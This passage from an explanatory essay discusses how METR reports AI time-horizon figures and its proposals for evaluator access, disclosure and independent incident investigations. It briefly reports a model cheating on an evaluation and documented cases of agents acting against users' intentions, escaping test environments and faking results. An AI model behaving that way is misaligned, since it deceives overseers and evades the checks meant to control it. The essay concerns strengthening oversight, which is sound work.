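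If evaluators refused to supply a figure, others would supply their own. Companies already publish their own charts, and outsiders extrapolate time horizons for models METR hasn't measured. A figure from an organisation that explains its method is better than either.

The argument against reporting a single number is that it encourages people to treat ability as one thing. Someone who hears "16 hours" has no reason to suspect that the same kind of model might have a time horizon of only two minutes at making coffee, or that it does much worse when someone is working against it. Those differences matter more to the threat of rogue replication than a few more hours on the programming time horizon would.

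A number also makes forecasts look more reliable than they are. The January list discusses the AI Futures timelines model, which uses growth in time horizons to predict when AI will be able to automate coding. One input is how much easier each further doubling of the time horizon becomes. There is little data on that input, yet changing it can move the predicted date anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace an employee who has a manager, or one who needs no manager.

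A single number seems worth publishing while the test can still measure the strongest models, if its range and what it measures appear beside it. METR's warning about values above 16 hours is a good example, because METR printed it on the graph. When The Decoder reproduced the graph, its caption mentioned the unreliable zone. METR's note on OpenAI's right to block conclusions appeared at the top of its summary but not on the graph, and neither outlet passed it on.

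When no figure is robust, the evaluator would do better to state its judgement first. METR could have opened its summary by saying that cheating had made the measurement unreliable and that other evidence put GPT-5.6 Sol near the best existing models. It was right to publish the three estimates, since they show how badly the test had failed, but readers who saw them first were likely to treat one as the result.

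### METR's proposals for informing the public

Better wording doesn't help if the evaluator can't get the information or can't publish it. METR's home page features a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Reuters describes what is probably the same proposal, which METR made on 14 October 2026. Under it, developers would let evaluators interview staff in private and publish assessments promptly, and would disclose redactions and limits on access.

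Private interviews with employees, prompt publication and disclosure of the limits a company sets on an evaluator would each address a problem that METR has met. Employees may be more candid about a model's failures if their managers don't hear the conversation. Prompt publication matters because METR's first review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research appeared in May, long after Anthropic had released the model. If a company has to disclose the limits it set, readers can tell whether an evaluator looked for a problem and found none or was not allowed to look.

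METR also wants the public to learn more from incidents. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR proposes that companies track such cases systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Incidents can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but they don't show how common it is unless someone also counts the times nothing went wrong.

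Companies are likely to resist the request for training data, which is among their most valuable secrets. The proposals also require more skilled investigators than there are now. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but Business Standard reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, was still struggling to hire enough researchers.

The largest obstacle is that companies can decline. Several of them signed a White House accord in September that commits them to independent outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. Under Anthropic's terms, METR can object publicly to a redaction, so readers would at least learn of the dispute. But under the terms Reuters describes, no third party is assigned to review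 the withheld material and decide who is right.
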